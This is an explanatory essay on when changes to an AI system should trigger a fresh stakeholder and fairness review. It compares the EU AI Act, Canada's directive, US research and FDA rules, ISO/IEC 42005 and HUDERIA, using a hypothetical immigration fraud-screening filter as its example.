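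They also mention that projects with vulnerable groups have run into a difficulty. Frequent changes to an interface can disrupt its users, and under some kinds of ethics-committee approval a team should change as little as possible after a certain stage. Such teams may need longer iterations. University researchers developing the filter under that kind of approval couldn't simply add a fraud score in the next sprint. The delay would annoy the agency, but it would also give someone time to reopen the list.

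### Who the customer wants the team to check

A team that updates its stakeholder list may still not be free to act on it, because the customer who asks for a change often decides what counts as success. The fullest account of this problem is *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio et al., 2022). The researchers interviewed product managers from ten AI teams and held workshops with seven of the teams about how to check whether a system works worse for some groups than for others.

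One team built fraud detection for money-transfer platforms. The fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to label almost every client a fraudster. The dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight" before the team made both sides sit down together. Nobody at that meeting represented the people whose transfers the system might wrongly label as fraud. A technical manager said it wasn't the team's role to choose the performance measure, because "the customer defines what is the best metric".

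According to a colleague, the team "gave in to the commercial point of view". In this case, that may have been good for honest people, because the platforms earned money from them and the business side therefore wanted fewer accusations. The immigration agency has no such reason to be lenient with applicants, so deferring to it could produce a much harsher fraud score.

Customers also influence which groups a team checks. In the workshops, each team named more stakeholders than it could cover in one evaluation, so it had to choose. Participants considered how severe the harm seemed, but also how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity would be, and what customers and markets needed. One participant mentioned British English, for which the team could quickly fix poor performance. Madaio and colleagues point out that speakers of British English are unlikely to get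 especially bad results.

Almost every team worked for an organisation that ranked markets in tiers and expanded into the most valuable ones first. A product manager worried that people in a third-tier market might get a useful feature two years later than everyone else. Other participants felt pressure to expand everywhere at once. Each new market changes the requirements and brings in new people, but the teams' launches didn't appear to depend on whether anyone had checked how well the system worked for those people. If the filter's translation supplier works this way, Tigrinya speakers are probably among the last it will serve.

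The study covers only ten teams and describes practice during the pandemic. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025, found that practitioners had since become more aware of ethical issues and that more companies had regular procedures for testing fairness. Yet more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, reported that companies give this work less priority than other AI development. People who check for bias often have to work to the product team's schedule, which leaves them time only for superficial tests.

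The review also found that practitioners struggle to keep ethical documentation up to date when models change quickly, and that it is often unclear whose job this is. This seriously weakens any method that relies on notes from earlier sprints. Most of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review provides better evidence that these problems are common than of what would fix them.

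Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, asked 26 practitioners how they handle fairness requirements. Ten said they gather them from stakeholders and experts, for example in discussions with clients and weekly meetings with supervisors. Eight described refining the requirements repeatedly, mostly because of problems with the data or the model's behaviour. Ten said their organisations don't officially document fairness requirements. One said everything happened through internal meetings.

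If the filter's developers agreed only in a meeting that the fraud score would never leave the agency, people may not realise later that granting the police request would break that promise.

The practitioners also said that developers, testers, managers, clients and labelling teams interpret fairness requirements, but the researchers' categories don't include the people whom the system judges. Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One said of a COVID-19 dataset that a model with more than 80% accuracy "is fair". By that standard, the filter's fraud score would pass easily, although most of the people it flags are honest.

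Newer research has started to treat commercial pressure as a normal condition of this work. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts from universities and industry about evaluating fairness under business constraints, because earlier methods often assumed ideal conditions. This seems sensible, since a company will soon stop using a method for updating stakeholder lists if it works only when the customer is patient.

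Customers can also push teams toward responsible AI. In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, teams became more willing to invest in it once customers showed a concrete interest. For example, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support when customers showed that they wanted more transparent systems. The immigration agency might ask for such explanations because it wants to lose fewer appeals, and applicants would also benefit.

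Applicants can't count on this, because they aren't the customer and the agency's interests won't always match theirs. The developers could help by including the necessary protection in their estimate for each change. For the police request, they would quote a price for exporting the scores, sending corrections whenever a caseworker clears someone, and checking for mix-ups between people with the same name. The agency could still refuse to pay for the corrections and the name checks, but it would have to say so.

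## When does a changed requirement call for a new review?

Developers who want to reopen the immigration filter's review are more likely to persuade the agency if a rule requires a new review. Several rules call for one after a change, but they set different triggers. Most leave the decision to the organisation that wants the change, and few require anyone to redo the list of affected people.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

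The AI Act provides for two reviews of a high-risk system. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some deployers, including public bodies such as the immigration agency, have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this means a change the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If another organisation makes such a change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

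Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Those changes are likely to be substantial. Four smaller ones are harder to classify:

- ranking applicants for every job the company advertises;
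- retraining the software on the latest 12 months of applications;
- adjusting the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings;
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

Any of these could change who gets an interview. Similarly, the immigration agency could change which applications the filter flags by lowering the score that triggers a flag, without changing the code.

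In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about which changes call for a new review. Most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are also unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, mentions only one published standard, on quality management.

The provider of a system like the filter is the first to judge whether a change calls for a new review. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, but only the biometric systems on that list currently involve an outside assessor. An authority can disagree with the provider later, but only if it learns of the change. Schnurr also notes that the Act doesn't appear to require an organisation that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider.

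A developer can repeat a conformity assessment without redoing the stakeholder list. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and a developer could address all of these without thinking of an applicant's flatmates. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's guidance on product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This avoids unnecessary work, but a developer who assumes that the same people are affected has little reason to check whether they are.

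### Article 27 and the list of affected people

The deployer's assessment does require a list. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the deployer must describe six things before it first uses the system:

- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
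- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* refers to "specific categories" of people affected "in the specific context of use". This supports dividing "applicants" into narrower groups, although recitals aren't binding.

If the deployer considers any of the six descriptions out of date, it must update the information. A description can become outdated without any change to the software. If the agency triples caseworkers' daily quota, for example, its description of human oversight is no longer accurate. However, the agency itself decides whether anything has changed, and although it must notify the authorities of its original results, the article does not explicitly require it to send them updates.

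Two shortcuts could leave people out. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, it may also copy in relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The data protection assessment starts with people whose data the agency holds, so it may well omit a flatmate who is not in the file but is at home when the police come.

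### When the EU duties begin

The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Migration is one of the fields listed there, as the law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Systems already in use by then get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the agency starts using the fraud score in November 2027, it might not have to complete an Article 27 assessment for almost three years, but if it waits until January 2028, it has to complete one before using the score.

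The grace period depends on the system's design, but a change in purpose can also count as a substantial modification. Sending scores to the police greatly changes the purpose but barely changes the design, so the agency could argue that the grace period continues. Against this, one could argue that a substantially modified system counts as a new one and so has no grace period. Raising the caseworkers' quota changes neither design nor purpose, so it would probably leave the grace period intact even though it weakens the main safeguard.

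### Rules outside the AI Act

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to review and update its Algorithmic Impact Assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. A senior official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for this. The assessment is a questionnaire that covers effects on the department's clients, but a department can update its answers without drawing up a new list of everyone affected.

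The American research rule is the strictest about when a change needs review. Researchers can't change an approved study until the review committee approves the change, unless they need to protect subjects from an immediate hazard. An experienced committee member can approve minor changes without a full meeting. The researchers don't decide for themselves whether a change matters. But the committee doesn't need a list of affected people beyond the study's subjects.

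The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. When a company applies to sell a device, it can include a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For a change outside the plan, the company first judges whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or would greatly alter the device's intended use. If so, the change generally needs a new application.

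The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives voluntary guidance on AI impact assessment. It lets organisations set their own timing and thresholds, but advises them to document the people the system affects.

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is also voluntary. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. It combines risk analysis with stakeholder engagement, and users repeat the process over the system's life. The proposal that preceded it, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), called for teams to respond to changes in a system's surroundings as well as in the system. For instance, if a war closed registry offices in one country, putting complete applications first would harm many more people, even though the software had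 not changed.

| Rule | What triggers a fresh look | Who decides | Does someone have to redo the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, conformity assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the assessed purpose | The provider, though an authority can disagree | No |
| AI Act, Article 27 | A change in any of the six descriptions | The deployer | Yes, if it considers the list out of date |
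| Canada's directive | A scheduled date, or a change in functionality or scope | The department | Not as a separate step |
| US research rule | Any change to an approved study | The review committee | No, and the focus is on subjects |
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the plan | The FDA for the plan, then the company | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Whatever the organisation chooses | The organisation | The standard recommends it |
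| HUDERIA | A change in the system or its surroundings | Whoever runs the assessment | Yes, through stakeholder engagement |

### How small changes escape a threshold

Suppose the agency reopens its review only if an update raises the number of honest applicants whom the fraud score flags by at least 10%. The score starts by flagging 490 of 9,800. Every three months, the developers release an update that raises the number by 9%. No single update triggers a review, but after two years the score flags 976 honest applicants, almost twice as many as at the start:

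490 × 1.09⁸ ≈ 976

The AI Act could have the same weakness. Its definition refers back to the original assessment but concerns "a change", so it is unclear whether several small changes count together. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for accumulated changes, while leaving routine updates alone. The series that includes Schnurr's paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would presumably prefer fewer reassessments. They aren't responsible for its conclusions, and the periodic check would add to their work, so the suggestion doesn't appear to favour them.

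The simplest remedy is to review the system at fixed intervals, so that a review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem or admitting that a change is important. An annual review would catch the fraud score after four updates, when it flags 692 honest applicants. But if the police request arrives a week after the annual review, the agency could send scores for almost a year before anyone looks at the consequences.

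The agency would catch the problem sooner by comparing each update with the version it originally reviewed. The second update brings the number to 582, which is 19% above the original, so the agency would reopen the review after six months. The same comparison would reveal a change of purpose, such as the police request.

Comparing a new use with the original purpose works only if someone recorded that purpose in enough detail. If the recorded purpose is "support immigration decisions", nearly any use will fit. Some systems have no assessed purpose. Schnurr describes a company that gives every employee a general-purpose assistant. Staff in the personnel department may begin by using it to summarise CVs and end up using it to compare candidates, without the company ever deciding to use AI in recruitment.

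Agreeing on changes in advance is best for routine updates. For the fraud score, the agency and the developers could allow retraining every three months, as long as the share of honest applicants flagged stays below 5.5% for every nationality and language group. They would set that limit before anyone has a deadline to meet. Because the limit applies to the total share flagged rather than to each increase, a series of small increases can't exceed it.

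Nobody will test for groups that aren't already on the stakeholder list. Providers can also describe the permitted changes so broadly that very little falls outside the plan. The FDA reviews the plans it receives, but under the AI Act the filter's developers would write and assess their own plan.

Even a well-written plan can miss an update's effects on other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software from several vendors. One program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor makes a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the ward alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, if the police use a cut-off based on the old fraud scores to choose whom to question, a planned update to the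 filter could send them to different people.

The decision to hold a new review should depend mainly on comparing the changed requirement with the original, because this can catch both gradual drift and a sudden change of purpose. The annual review is a backup for changes that nobody reported.

### The three changes to the immigration filter

The rules differ most on the agency's request to put complete applications first, which looks like the most harmless of its requests. No single agency would be subject to all of these rules. The research rule would apply only during a university trial, and the FDA row is an analogy. The entries are interpretations, since no authority has ruled on this hypothetical filter.

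| Rule | Complete applications first | Fraud score | Scores to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, conformity assessment | Perhaps not | Yes | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Perhaps not | Yes, before first use | An update, if the agency considers one necessary |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this counts as a change in scope |
| US research rule | Yes, possibly by one committee member | Yes | Yes |
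| FDA change plans | No, if the plan includes it | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Depends on the agency's threshold | Very likely | Very likely |
| HUDERIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The uncertainty under the AI Act comes from an exemption that lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if it only prepares for a decision and poses no significant risk of harm. The developers could claim this exemption for software that displays documents, and perhaps for software that checks whether any are missing. They would have to document their reasons, and an authority could overrule them. If the classification stood, neither of the Act's two reviews would apply.

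The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the agency would lose it when the software added the fraud score. By then, the software might have spent months moving people with missing papers to the back of the queue. Some of their children would have passed the age limit before the agency first had to list the affected groups. The Canadian directive would have required the agency to update its assessment when the sorting began.

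Most of the rules would probably require another review before the scores went to the police, but that review might not consider the flatmates. The agency could decide that its Article 27 list is still accurate. A Canadian department would answer questions mainly about its clients, and a research committee might treat a later arrest as a long-range effect. A team should therefore redo its own stakeholder table even if it complies with one of these rules.

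### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines these rules. It is stricter than the AI Act, and no regulator has adopted it. All three additions to the filter would reopen the review. Even the new queue order would, because it divides applicants into two groups, one of which could lose months.

1. **Describe the total change.** Compare the system as it would be after the request with the last version that had a full review. Include new quotas, settings and recipients of the output, even if the code stays the same.
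2. **Redo the stakeholder table.** Look for new people, and for existing groups that the change would treat differently.
3. **Reopen the full review before release** if the total change exposes a new or divided group to serious harm, gives data or results a new purpose, makes an existing error more harmful, or weakens a safeguard.
4. **Otherwise, check the plan.** If the change is within limits agreed in advance, make it and record it. If it isn't, reassess the parts of the review that it affects.
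5. **Get a second opinion on any decision not to reopen the review.** The person who confirms it should be neither the one who requested the change nor the one who will build it, and should write down the reasons.
6. **Repeat the full review on a fixed date,** at least once a year for a system that can keep families apart, even if nobody has reported a change.
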